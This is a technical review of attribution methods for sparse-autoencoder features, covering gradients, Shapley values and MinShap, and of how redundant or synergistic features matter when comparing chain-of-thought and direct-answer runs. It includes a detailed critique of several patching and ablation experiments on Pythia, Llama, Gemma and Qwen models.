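Features that respond to reasoning text don't necessarily affect the answer. Attribution methods therefore take a model output, such as the log-probability of the correct answer, and divide the credit for it among the features according to their estimated effects. The fastest methods score every feature from a few runs of the model. But each feature gets a single score, which can't show whether its effect overlaps with another feature's or depends on that feature.

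### Estimating effects from gradients

The gradient of the output with respect to a feature measures how fast the output changes when the feature's strength changes slightly. *Gradient times input* multiplies this rate by the feature's distance from a baseline:

scoreᵢ = (fᵢ − bᵢ) · ∂L/∂fᵢ

Here L is the output, fᵢ is the feature's strength and bᵢ is its baseline strength. If a feature has a strength of 3, a baseline of 1 and a gradient of 0.4, its score is 0.8. The method estimates that moving the feature from its baseline to its current strength added 0.8 to the log-probability. A baseline of zero is a poor choice for SAE features, because every inactive feature then scores zero. For example, if a feature suppresses the right answer in a direct-answer run and the CoT prompt turns it off, it scores zero in the CoT run even though turning it off helped.

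*Attribution patching* takes the baseline from a second run. To estimate the effect of inserting a CoT feature into a direct-answer run, it multiplies the difference between the feature's strengths in the two runs by the gradient in the direct-answer run. To estimate the effect of removing the feature, it uses the gradient in the CoT run. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together, while actual patching takes a separate forward pass for each one (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*). In Chinchilla 70B, a prompt of 1,024 tokens has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch.

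*Integrated gradients* replaces the local gradient in the formula with the average gradient as all the features move together in a straight line from their baselines to their current strengths. The scores then add up to the total change in L, which gradient times input does not guarantee.

### Pairs with a gradient of zero

The three-case table from the opening section isn't enough to calculate gradients, because they depend on how the output changes between the direct-answer and CoT values. Let a and b be the strengths of features A and B, scaled so that 0 is the direct-answer value and 1 is the CoT value. The functions below are simple choices that match the table at 0 and 1. The scores are for A, and B's are the same.

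| Case | Gain in log-probability | Gradient score in the direct-answer run | Gradient score in the CoT run | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 2 · min(1, a + b) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive | a + b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Synergistic | 2ab | 0 | 2 | 1 |

In the redundant case, the gain stops growing once a + b reaches 1, and a + b is 2 in the CoT run. A small change to either feature in that run doesn't affect the gain, so both features score zero even though they produce the entire gain. In the synergistic case, the gradient for A is 2b, which is zero in the direct-answer run because B is absent.

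These zeros are accurate, and actually patching single features would also give zeros. Measuring the gradient in both runs is more useful. In this example, A's score in the CoT run minus its score in the direct-answer run equals the interaction (−2, 0 or +2). In a real model, though, a feature's gradient can also change because its own effect levels off or because some other feature differs between the runs. A large difference is therefore a reason to look for a partner feature, but it doesn't identify one.

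Gradients can also misestimate the effect of a single feature. The log-probability of the answer changes with the answer's logit at a rate of 1 − p, where p is the answer's probability. At p = 99%, the gradient predicts that lowering the logit by 5 will reduce the log-probability by 0.05. The actual reduction is about 0.91, because the probability falls to 40%. Models that answer confidently after a CoT prompt are in this region, where the gradient is close to zero.

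Kramár and colleagues found two other sources of false negatives. The first is that attention weights can saturate, which makes the gradient almost zero even where a larger change would affect the output. To fix this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use gradients only for the rest of the model. The second is that a component's direct effect on the output can nearly cancel its effect through later layers, so a small error in either estimate can hide a real total effect. To reduce this problem, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute scores. They use the improved scores to decide which components to patch first, and rely on the actual patching for the result.

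Integrated gradients avoids the zeros in the example because its path passes through the region where the features have an effect. But it gives every feature a score of 1, so it can't distinguish the three cases.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. They apply to features through the value function v(S), the gain when the features in S are present. Imagine adding the features one by one in a random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average, over all possible orders, of the gain it adds at its turn:

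φᵢ = average of [v(features before i, plus i) − v(features before i)]

A pair has only two orders, A then B and B then A, so the calculation is short.

| Case | Gain from A when added first | Gain from A when added second | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Additive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Synergistic | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Ranking features by Shapley value therefore does not distinguish redundant features from additive or synergistic ones. The two columns of gains show the difference, but averaging them removes this information. The same is true of larger groups, because Shapley values always add up to the total gain and features with identical roles get equal shares. If a hundred interchangeable features together produce a gain of 2, each has a value of 0.02, whether they are copies of each other, contribute separately, or have an effect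 only when all of them are present.

SHAP is a family of methods for calculating or approximating Shapley values. Approximation is usually necessary because an exact calculation for 100 features would generally require computing v for about 10³⁰ subsets. Sampling 50 random orders takes about 5,000 runs of the model. The results also depend on the values given to absent features. *MinShap* describes a version for SAEs that sets them to zero. Comparing CoT with direct answers requires setting them to their direct-answer values.

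Duplicate features in the SAE's dictionary can also distort the scores. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined more than 600 SAEs and counted two features as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. Duplicates were more common among the features that dominate the SAE's description of an activation. In the median SAE, the quarter of features with the largest average share of total activation had 1.64 times as many duplicates per feature as the average active feature.

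Some of these duplicates are active in different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call *feature sharding*. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature responded to "the" and another to possessives. The first was active at 316 positions and the second at 57, but they were active together at only 7. Yet when Zhang and Wang added each feature's direction to the model's activations where neither was normally active, the effects on the output were nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.943. On any one input, attribution credits whichever shard is active. Averaging over inputs then divides the credit among the shards, just as feature splitting divides a difference in mean strength. Shards like these are duplicates in the dictionary, but they are rarely redundant in a single run because they are rarely active together.

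### Scoring pairs

The obvious repair is to score pairs instead of single features. The pairwise Shapley interaction index is the average of

v(S, A, B) − v(S, A) − v(S, B) + v(S)

where S is the set of features that come before the pair when A and B enter a random order as one unit. With no other features, S is always empty, and the index equals the interaction: −2, 0 or +2. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) cites two variants, the Shapley–Taylor index and Faith-Shap, which also score the single features so that all the scores add up to the total gain. Both give the redundant pair 2 and 2 for the features and −2 for the pair, and the synergistic pair 0, 0 and +2.

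The main difficulty is the amount of computation. A dictionary of 10,000 features has 49,995,000 pairs. Testing them all for one question and one background S takes about 50 million runs, or 14 hours at a thousand runs per second. With 100 questions and 100 backgrounds for each, it would take about 16 years. There are also about 167 billion triples.

Most of these tests are unnecessary, because a feature with the same strength in both runs cannot contribute to v, and most SAE features are inactive in both. If 50 features differ at the position of interest, that leaves 1,225 pairs to test. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reduces the number of runs by assuming that only a few interactions are large. *PolySAE* (2026) suggests that choosing pairs that are often active together would work poorly. It trains a modified SAE whose decoder includes terms for combinations of features. The learned strength of these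 interactions had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the features occurred together. However, these interactions help to reconstruct activations and may differ from the ones that affect answers.

The index also weakens in large groups. With three copies of the same information, any one of which is enough, the interaction between A and B is −2 when C is absent and 0 when C is present, so the index is −1. With a hundred copies it's about −0.02, because any earlier copy makes both A and B superfluous. For a condition that needs a hundred features, it's about +0.02. The signs are still correct, but the values are so small that extreme redundancy and extreme synergy can both look almost additive pair by pair, and sampling noise could easily hide the effect.

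### A Shapley variant built for redundancy

The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features can be added. *MinShap* takes the minimum instead, so a feature scores above zero only if it adds something in every order. Its main example is a chain of three variables, X₁ → X₂ → X₃, where each variable is a noisy copy of the one before and only X₃ directly determines the outcome. The Shapley values are 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83, so all three variables appear to matter. The minimum contributions are 0, 0 and 1, because X₁ and X₂ add nothing once X₃ is known.

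MinShap works well when one feature makes the others unnecessary. When two features can replace each other, both score zero, and a researcher who discards them both loses the gain of 2. The synergistic pair also scores zero, because each feature adds nothing when it comes first. Only the additive pair scores 1 and 1, so MinShap can separate additive features from the rest but can't distinguish redundancy from synergy.

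*MinShap* assumes that a useless feature stays useless as others are added, which is false when features are synergistic. It argues that this assumption should hold approximately for SAE features because an SAE describes an activation as a sum of features. But later layers are nonlinear, so features that add up within the activation need not have additive effects on the answer. The assumption also rules out synergy in advance, which is one of the possible results in a study of redundant and complementary encoding. *MinShap* tested its method on simulated data and standard datasets of wine quality and house prices, not on language models.

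### Attribution scores compared with interventions

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested whether attribution scores for SAE features predict the effects of changing those features. The experiments used GPT-2 Small with a 32,768-feature SAE on layer 7. The task was classifying the sentiment of sentences from movie reviews, not reasoning.

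They trained a linear classifier (76.1% accuracy) and a small neural network (73.5%) to predict a sentence's sentiment from its SAE features at the last token. They then explained the classifiers' outputs with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input, and averaged the scores over 2,000 sentences. They computed the baselines from average feature strengths because about 87% of the strengths were zero.

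To measure real effects, they changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2, either setting it to zero or steering it (here, adding to its strength), and measured the difference between the model's logits for "wonderful" and "awful". They then calculated two rank correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1, between the scores and the effects of steering. One compared sizes and the other took account of direction. The results below are for the 116 features that were often active and had a non-zero weight in the linear classifier.

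| Classifier and method | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: all three methods | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear: raw classifier weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Network: SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Network: integrated gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Network: gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Asterisks mark the correlations that remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. The three methods are mathematically identical for a linear classifier, so their agreement there is uninformative. For the network, where they can differ, their rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, well above any method's correlation with the measured effects. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore a poor substitute for an intervention. Even the significant results were fragile. In ten random samples of 20 features each, no correlation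 survived the correction, although samples that small could easily miss a moderate effect.

The attribution methods may not be the only reason for the low correlations. The scores explain a classifier's output, while the interventions measure GPT-2's choice of words, and the classifier may use features that GPT-2 doesn't. Redundancy could also lower the correlations. In the redundant pair, each feature has a Shapley value of 1, but removing either one alone has no effect, so a score can divide the joint gain correctly without predicting the result of an ablation. Xie and Al-Moubayed did not ablate features jointly, so their results can't separate these explanations.

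Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiment with edited sentences is more relevant to distributed information. In 100 pairs of sentences, they either deleted the only sentiment word or added a short clause with one. They used AUROC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, to measure how well the attribution scores picked out the features whose strength had changed. SHAP's AUROC was 0.79 for insertions but only 0.52 for deletions, even though GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another possible reason is that the attribution scores describe the edited sentence, where a feature for the deleted word may no longer be active.

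### Features that predict errors and features that change answers

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, compared prediction with causal effect in multiple-choice questions. They used the 1-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 on eight datasets in areas such as science, medicine and common sense. They presented each question in several prompt formats and option orders.

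Classifiers trained on SAE features at the end of the prompt predicted whether the model would answer wrongly with an average AUROC of 0.715. When the model also wrote out some reasoning, classifiers trained on features from that text reached 0.74. But a feature can predict errors because it responds to a topic, a format or the letter of the correct option. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore scored each feature's dependence on four such confounds and excluded those with high scores. Only 2,205 of 81,304 candidates passed this filter and the others.

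From the best 300 features, they chose 55 using *direct logit attribution*, which multiplies a feature's strength by how far its direction points towards the correct option's logit and away from the strongest wrong option's logit. This is essentially gradient times input for the direct route to the output, so it leaves out everything the later layers do with the feature.

They then intervened on one feature at a time, by setting it to zero or its average, or by increasing it. They measured the margin between the logits of the correct option and the strongest wrong one. At the question or option tokens, intervening on the selected features changed the margin by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for random active features. It corrected 0.189% of initially wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for the random features. In total, 41,280 interventions on the selected features corrected 35 answers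 and made 36 correct answers wrong. At the end of the prompt, the selected features had a smaller effect on the margin than random ones (0.154 compared with 0.237).

An adapted version of HalluSAE, an earlier method for detecting hallucinations, shows the gap even more clearly. Its features predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.761 for random features. They changed the margin by an average of 1.76, more than seven times as much as random features. Yet in 3,650 interventions they corrected five answers and made nine correct answers wrong. About 95% of the HalluSAE features failed the test for confounds. They were also active far more often than the other features, which may explain some of their influence. Predicting an error, influencing the logits and correcting the error are thus separate properties, and a high score on one is weak evidence for the others.

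The edits rarely corrected an answer, which is consistent with redundancy, since other features could compensate for the edited one. It's equally consistent with synergy, if correcting an answer requires changing several features together, or with the selected features being unimportant. Nourbakhsh and colleagues made no joint interventions that could distinguish these possibilities. They also didn't intervene at the tokens of the written reasoning, because their method couldn't edit features while the model was generating text.

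### Nominating candidates for joint tests

Attribution scores are useful for choosing which features to test together. A hundred candidates form only 4,950 pairs, few enough to test directly. The scores should come from both the CoT run and the direct-answer run, because rankings from the CoT run alone can miss redundant pairs and rankings from the direct-answer run alone can miss synergistic ones. Integrated gradients can identify candidates for both kinds of pair but can't distinguish between them.

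Candidate features need to be tested jointly before a researcher rejects them. The usual next step would be to patch each candidate alone and discard those without an effect, as Kramár and colleagues do to eliminate false positives. That is reasonable when the aim is to find components that matter individually, but here it would discard the pairs that the scores were supposed to find. Removing features one at a time misses redundant pairs, and inserting them one at a time misses synergistic pairs.

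Large groups of features can still be missed, because if a hundred features share a gain of 2, each may score too low to make the list. Kramár and colleagues check for missed components by patching random subsets of the low-scoring ones. The same check could reveal a group if it both inserts and removes subsets. Both are needed because a subset of redundant copies has an effect only when inserted, while a subset of features that are jointly required has an effect only when removed.

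## Inserting features from a chain-of-thought run into a direct-answer run

Chen and colleagues inserted varying numbers of features from a chain-of-thought run into a direct-answer run to test whether the features could improve the answer. The resulting curves fit redundant encoding better than complementary encoding. However, gaps in the experiment's design leave it unclear whether the inserted features caused the improvement.

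### Setting up the two runs

The experiment used Pythia-2.8B and the much smaller Pythia-70M, which has 6 layers and 512 numbers per activation. The problems came from the GSM8K training set. The CoT prompt put the same three examples with detailed solutions before each problem. The direct-answer prompt contained only the problem.

Chen and colleagues recorded the layer 2 activation at the last token of the prompt. They trained separate SAEs on the activations from each prompt, with dictionary ratios of 4 and 8. A ratio of 4 means four features for every number in the activation, which gives 10,240 features for the larger model and 2,048 for the smaller one. A ratio of 8 doubles both counts.

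For each problem, they chose the K features to insert in two ways:

- Top-K takes the K features whose strengths differ most between the two runs.
- Random-K takes K features at random, as a control.

A *patch curve* plots the gain in the log-probability of the correct answer against K. In the preprint, K doubles from 2 to 128, while the published version gives a range of 1 to 256. Each condition used up to 1,000 problems. They also ran the experiment in reverse, inserting direct-answer features into the CoT run. The same experiments appear in more detail in a master's thesis by Chen (2025), *Is Chain-of-Thought Faithfully Reasoning in Large Language Models?*

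### The patch curves

The table gives the top-K results in both directions, as changes in log-probability.

| Model | Ratio | CoT features into the direct-answer run | Direct-answer features into the CoT run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 4 | Over +2.5 at K = 2, then a slow fall to about +1.8 | Roughly flat |
| Pythia-2.8B | 8 | Over +3.2 at K = 2, then about +2.4 | A gradual rise |
| Pythia-70M | 4 | No gain, and a fall to about −8 | A less steep fall |
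| Pythia-70M | 8 | Below zero throughout, at worst about −3 | About +3 at K = 2, then about +1 |

In the larger model, inserting just two features produced the biggest reported gain. A gain of 2.5 multiplies the answer's probability by about 12, and a gain of 1.8 multiplies it by about 6. With K fixed at 20, most problems showed a gain. In Pythia-70M, gains and losses were about equally common, and some were as large as 30.

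The preprint calls the difference between the models "a clear scale threshold", which the published version softens to "a clear contrast for these two scales". Both wordings attribute the difference to size, but the relative depth of layer 2 also differs between the models. It is a third of the way through Pythia-70M and a sixteenth of the way through Pythia-2.8B, so the smaller model has far fewer layers left to process the inserted features.

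One of the reverse results, for Pythia-2.8B at a ratio of 8, is hard to interpret. Chen describes a rising curve and concludes that direct-answer features progressively harm the CoT run, but on a log-probability scale a rising curve would mean that they help. Chen first defines a score on which lower values are better and then replaces it with log-probability, so the description may be left over from the earlier score.

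Random-K often beat top-K in Pythia-2.8B, but the text gives only one example of the margin, in which the model's confidence in the correct answer "improves from 1.2 to 4.3". These numbers can't be log-probabilities, which are never above zero. They could be the gains from top-K and random-K, but 1.2 is lower than any value the text gives for the top-K curve in this model. The abstract uses the same numbers to illustrate a different finding, about sparsity and interpretability.

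### Many moderately active features

Chen and colleagues infer that the useful information is spread across many moderately active features. On this view, top-K selection picks a few strong features and misses weaker ones that support the answer, while random selection is more likely to include some of them.

They connect this to a second finding, that under the CoT prompt most entries of the activation were close to zero and the number of neurons associated with each SAE feature varied more across features. They call this "structured sparsity" and argue that it explains why random selection worked. But the number of neurons associated with a feature doesn't show whether the feature shares information with others. If CoT prompting also leaves fewer features active, as they report, random selection should be less likely to include a useful one.

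To test how easy the features are to describe, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write a description of each one and then use it to predict where the feature would be active. In Pythia-2.8B, the predictions had an average correlation with the actual activation strengths of 0.056 for CoT features and −0.013 for direct-answer features. The difference is statistically significant, but both correlations are so close to zero that the descriptions hardly explain what the features do.

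Chen goes further than the paper and calls the CoT features "semantically redundant and complementary", because the gain appeared under both selection methods. Two features can't be both redundant and complementary in their effect on the same answer, although some pairs could be redundant and others complementary. A gain that doesn't depend on which features are inserted is evidence that the features are redundant, but it provides little support for calling them complementary.

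### Redundancy and the shape of the curve

The two patch curves together could in principle distinguish the possibilities. Suppose 128 features produce a total gain of 2.4, and random-K draws only from these 128. The table shows the expected gain under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Top 2 | Random 2 | All 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 copies, any one of which is enough | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 128 equal and separate contributions | 0.04 | 0.04 | 2.4 |
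| Separate contributions of 1.2 from the top two features only | 2.4 | 0.04 | 2.4 |
| One condition that requires all 128 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |

The early peak in Pythia-2.8B rules out the second and fourth rows. The remaining explanations are that the features are redundant or that only the top two matter. Inserting a random pair of features would distinguish between these, because it would produce the full gain only if the features were redundant.

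Chen and colleagues plot a random-K curve but don't discuss its shape or state whether random pairs did as well as the top pair. They report only that random-K often beats top-K, which is compatible with both redundant and complementary encoding. If the features are complementary and the size of a feature's change in strength is a poor guide to its effect, random-K can beat top-K. If the features are exact copies, random-K should only tie with top-K, unless some top-ranked features work against the answer.

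At a ratio of 4, adding the next 126 features after K = 2 reduces the gain by about 0.7, whereas copies of the first two would keep the curve level. Some of the added features may suppress the correct answer or interfere with the first two. Chen reasonably notes that a flat patch curve can indicate redundancy, but a limit on the possible gain would also flatten the curve. Neither the paper nor the thesis gives the answer's probability before the insertion, so it's unclear how much it could have risen.

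### Features of a prompt with worked examples

The CoT features in this experiment are taken at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, so they come from processing three solved problems and a new one. They might include early preparation for solving the new problem but can't include the results of written steps. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that intervening only at the final token doesn't trace causal effects through the reasoning process.

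Such preparation is less likely at layer 2, which Chen and colleagues chose because earlier research had found SAE features easier to interpret in early layers. A word problem with several steps needs a sequence of computations, but only the first few of Pythia-2.8B's 32 layers have run by then. Features there are more likely to represent the current token and its recent context than an intermediate result such as a subtotal.

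The two prompts differ in more than whether they encourage reasoning. The worked examples also show the question-and-answer format, the arithmetic subject matter, and the layout of a solution. Any of these could make a number more likely as the next token. A fairer comparison would give the direct-answer prompt the same three problems with their final answers but no steps.

Format and reasoning may be hard to separate even with a better prompt. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) intervened on three features that were highly active when a model reasoned at length. The model then used 30 to 40 fewer pieces of LaTeX notation per 1,000 tokens and often stopped putting its final answer in a box. The paper concludes that these features carry both reasoning and formatting. They could instead be mainly formatting features. Ma and colleagues similarly found that many supposed reasoning features respond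 to a few inserted words.

The way the prompts end could matter even more. The CoT prompt puts the new problem in a template that ends with "A:". Chen and colleagues say that the direct-answer prompt contains only the problem, but they don't say whether it has the same ending. If it ends with the problem's last character, usually a question mark, then the two activations belong to different tokens, and much of the difference between them at layer 2 would reflect the tokens themselves. The top two features might then encode only that an answer comes next, which would be enough for the later layers to raise the probability of a number.

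The prompts may also have been truncated, because both were limited to 256 tokens. The CoT prompt has to fit four problems and three solutions into that space, an average of about 37 tokens each, or fewer than 30 English words. GSM8K problems are often longer. Chen says that the experiment avoided truncation "subject only to a maximum input length", which doesn't establish whether the prompts fitted. If they didn't, cutting the beginning would remove part of the first example. Cutting the end, which is the usual default, could remove the new problem itself, and the "CoT activation" would then be the same for every problem. Neither text includes the examples, so it remains unclear whether any prompts were truncated.

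### Two dictionaries with unrelated numbering

The insertion formula copies the strength of feature i from the CoT run into feature i of the direct-answer run. This makes sense only if feature i means the same thing in both runs. But Chen and colleagues describe training two SAEs to obtain "distinct feature dictionaries", and an SAE's numbering is arbitrary, so feature 17 might respond to currency in one SAE and to commas in the other.

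*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that SAEs with similar performance may not have learned the same features. In its tests on Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 1% of the data scored 0.995 on a measure of how well the model works with the reconstructed activations, compared with 0.997 for one trained on all the data. So even if both of Chen and colleagues' SAEs reconstruct activations well, their features may not correspond. Starting both from the same random values might keep some features aligned, but neither text mentions doing this.

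If the experiment did combine the two dictionaries, top-K would rank differences between unrelated features. A feature could rank first simply because the feature it was compared with in the other dictionary was inactive. The top-K selection would then be partly arbitrary, which would make it less surprising that random-K often did better.

The thesis's formula also uses a single decoder without specifying which, and either choice causes a problem if the two runs were encoded with different SAEs. The direct-answer decoder would multiply each inserted strength by a direction unrelated to the original CoT feature. The CoT decoder would decode the inserted features correctly but all the others incorrectly, because their strengths came from the direct-answer SAE. The experimenters may have encoded both runs with the same SAE when patching, which would remove the problem. Wang and colleagues avoid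 the ambiguity by using the same SAE for both runs.

### Random draws that miss the active features

The paper describes random-K in two incompatible ways. According to the methods section, it samples uniformly from the full dictionary, but according to the results section, it samples features active in the CoT run. The difference is large because most SAE features are inactive in both runs, and inserting one of those changes nothing.

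Neither text reports how many features were active, but the SAEs in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* have about 5 active features per token in the first layer and up to 70 in later ones. If 50 of the 10,240 features in the Pythia-2.8B dictionary were active in at least one of the two runs, a random pair would include at least one of them about 1% of the time. Even with K = 128, a random set would include at least one only 47% of the time. Some SAEs are much less sparse. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, about 12% of the features in one dictionary are active at a time. At that rate, a random pair would still contain no active features 78% of the time.

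If the methods section is right, random-K with a small K usually inserts nothing, so its success over top-K would mean that the model did better without the CoT features than with them. If the results section is right, random-K is a reasonable test of whether the top-ranked features are special, but the experiment would also need a control that inserts features unrelated to the CoT prompt.

### The missing baseline at K = 0

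An insertion that changes no features can still change the output. Chen defines the gain relative to the direct-answer run before patching, which uses the original activation x. The patched run uses an activation that the SAE has rebuilt from its features, and the formula doesn't add back what the SAE failed to reconstruct. The reported gain is therefore the sum of two effects:

gain = [log P(x̂ with features inserted) − log P(x̂)] + [log P(x̂) − log P(x)]

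Here P is the probability of the correct answer, and x̂ is the rebuilt direct-answer activation with nothing inserted. The first bracket is the effect of the CoT features and corresponds to the value function v(S) from the opening section. The second is the effect of the reconstruction alone. It is the same for every K and could be measured at K = 0, but neither the paper nor the thesis reports that measurement.

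The reconstruction could account for the whole published pattern. As a hypothetical example, if it raised the log-probability by 3, and inserting the top two features then lowered it by 0.5 while inserting the top 128 lowered it by 1.2, the top-K curve would start at 2.5 and settle at 1.8, as it does for Pythia-2.8B at a ratio of 4. Random-K, if it drew from the full dictionary, would change few of the features and stay near 3, above top-K. The results are therefore compatible with CoT features that lower the log-probability.

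Replacing an activation with an imperfect copy usually makes a model slightly worse on average, but it can improve individual answers. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* reports that reconstruction raised GPT-2 Small's average prediction loss on ordinary text from 3.3 to as much as 3.6. If a model gives the correct answer a very low probability, however, a disturbance that makes its predictions less confident can raise that probability. An increase from 0.1% to 1% is already a gain of 2.3 in log-probability. Pythia-70M gained 30 on some problems, which is possible only if the correct answer's initial probability was below one in ten trillion.

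The reverse experiments provide mixed evidence. In Pythia-70M at a ratio of 8, inserting two direct-answer features into the CoT run produced a gain of about 3, as large as the main result in the bigger model. Those features came from the prompt without any examples, so reconstruction seems a more natural explanation than Chen and colleagues' interpretation that the first few inserted features support CoT-style reasoning. In Pythia-2.8B at a ratio of 4, however, the reverse curve is roughly flat and shows little benefit, so reconstructing the CoT activation apparently had little effect. That makes a large reconstruction effect in the direct-answer run somewhat less likely but doesn't rule it out, since the two runs differ in their activations and starting probabilities.

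The reported p < 0.001 doesn't rule out a reconstruction effect, because such an effect would also be significant if it appeared on most problems. The code Chen and colleagues cite should show which decoder and which version of random-K they used. Measuring the curve at K = 0 would require only one more run per problem.

### Inserting activations from written reasoning

Neither the paper nor the thesis reports how many GSM8K problems the Pythia models solved with either prompt. We therefore don't know whether CoT prompting helped Pythia-2.8B, and so whether there was any useful reasoning to transfer. A higher log-probability for the right answer doesn't settle this, because the model may still assign a higher probability to a wrong one.

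Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested models that clearly benefit from step-by-step reasoning. On GSM8K, asking for such reasoning, with no worked examples in the prompt, raised accuracy from 8.7% to 84.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 19.8% to 89.2% in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers replaced the activation at the last token of the direct-answer prompt with the activation of a single token from the model's written reasoning, taken from the same layer. They then let the model continue and checked its final answer. They used whole activations, so the results don't depend on an SAE.

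For more than 99% of the problems, at least one of these insertions led to the right answer, but each problem had a very large number of attempts, covering every token of the reasoning at about half the layers. The average success rate is more informative. It ranged from 18.2% at the worst layer to 32.7% at the best in Llama, and from 24.4% to 35.3% in Qwen. Many activations from the same piece of reasoning were therefore sufficient on their own, as redundancy across tokens would predict. But all the insertions went into the same position, so the experiment couldn't test two together. Each activation also contains many features, which could still complement one another.

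It's also unclear what the inserted activations supplied. Mehrafarin and colleagues found that in Llama, activations from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time and those from the numbers in calculations only 13.2%. Activations from the earliest quarter of the reasoning succeeded 33.6% of the time and those from the last quarter 22.0%. If the activations supplied intermediate results, numbers and late steps should have worked best. Activations from verbs and names often led the model to write out its own correct reasoning. Inserting them may do little more than prompt the model to start reasoning, and many tokens could do that without each holding a copy of the solution.

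A control in the same study shows why a K = 0 measurement matters. When the experimenters replaced the activations behind successful insertions with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of the insertions still led to the right answer. The model could probably already answer some of these problems directly, and an arbitrary disturbance would have been enough for the rest.

In a follow-up on 25 reasoning tasks in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) tested whether the useful content is specific to each question. They sorted the activations from a question's written reasoning by whether inserting them had produced the right answer. They averaged each group and subtracted half of the unsuccessful average from the successful one. Before the model answered, they rotated the last activation of the direct-answer prompt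 to point in the resulting direction. Average accuracy rose from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen, above the 69% and 77% reached with CoT prompting. When they used one average direction per task instead, accuracy was 46% and 50%, no better than without intervention.

A general instruction to reason or answer format would have remained after averaging, so the gain must depend on something specific to the question, which may partly be the answer itself. The experimenters needed the correct answers to sort the activations, and on a yes-or-no question the successful group may consist largely of activations that favour the right option. Rotating towards the unsuccessful average reduced accuracy to 9% and 16%, far below the direct-answer level, which suggests that the sorting does separate activations by the answer they favour.

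The same comparison would help interpret Chen and colleagues' experiment. If features from the CoT run of a different problem raised the log-probability just as much, the gain would come from the prompt's general format rather than from reasoning about the problem.

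## Removing features and measuring the loss

Researchers have to remove features to find out whether a model needs them. Wang and colleagues removed dozens of features at once and found large losses in most settings. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* suppressed one feature at a time in a reasoning model and concluded that its reasoning has little redundancy. Neither study removed the same features both one at a time and together, but some of Wang and colleagues' checks come close to doing so.

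### One dictionary for both runs

Wang and colleagues ran each question twice. In the direct-answer run, the model answered immediately. In the CoT run, it first wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers then fed the question and the reasoning back in. They recorded the activation at the answer position in each run and encoded both with the same SAE. They called a feature shared if it was active in both runs. Finally, they subtracted the contributions of all the shared features from the direct-answer activation, at one layer at a time, and measured

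Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with the shared features removed)

The study uses the model's own answer, whether right or wrong, and covers only questions on which both runs gave the same answer. This keeps the accuracy gain from CoT out of the comparison, but it also excludes every question that the model got right only after writing out its reasoning. Those are the questions for which one would most like to know how the useful information is encoded.

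The experiments covered five models, using published SAEs, and four datasets: GSM8K, LogiQA (logic questions), and OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy (both multiple-choice science questions). On average, the shared set contained 10 to 14 of about 18 active features in Llama-3.1-8B, 25 to 57 of the 57 to 93 active features in the two Gemma-2 models, and 33 to 61 of the 100 active features in the two Qwen3 models.

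### The size of the loss

The table gives Δp averaged over layers, with the value at the best layer in brackets. A value of 0.64 means the answer's probability fell by 64 percentage points.

| Model | GSM8K | LogiQA | OpenbookQA | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 (0.06) | 0.15 (0.35) | 0.28 (0.59) | 0.37 (0.81) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.12 (0.18) | 0.20 (0.27) | 0.28 (0.38) | 0.48 (0.62) |
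| Gemma-2-9B | 0.12 (0.28) | 0.36 (0.41) | 0.60 (0.68) | 0.81 (0.90) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.16 (0.19) | 0.51 (0.57) | 0.59 (0.69) | 0.80 (0.89) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.17 (0.20) | 0.64 (0.71) | 0.80 (0.87) | 0.92 (0.98) |

Removing the shared features clearly has an effect, but that alone is weak evidence about whether they are redundant. In the three-case table from the opening section, removing both features causes a loss of 2 whether the pair is redundant, additive or synergistic. The cases differ only in the loss from removing one feature.

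The differences between datasets are also hard to interpret, because an answer can't lose more probability than it had, and Wang and colleagues don't report the starting probabilities. On GSM8K, a model without written reasoning probably gives even its preferred answer a low probability. Another of their results supports this. Removing an equal number of the strongest features from Qwen3-8B lowered the answer's probability by 0.19 in the direct-answer run on GSM8K but by 0.74 in the CoT run, where the model can read its own working. On LogiQA the two drops were close, at 0.68 and 0.74. Higher starting probabilities could also explain their finding that larger models depend more on shared features, since larger models may be more confident.

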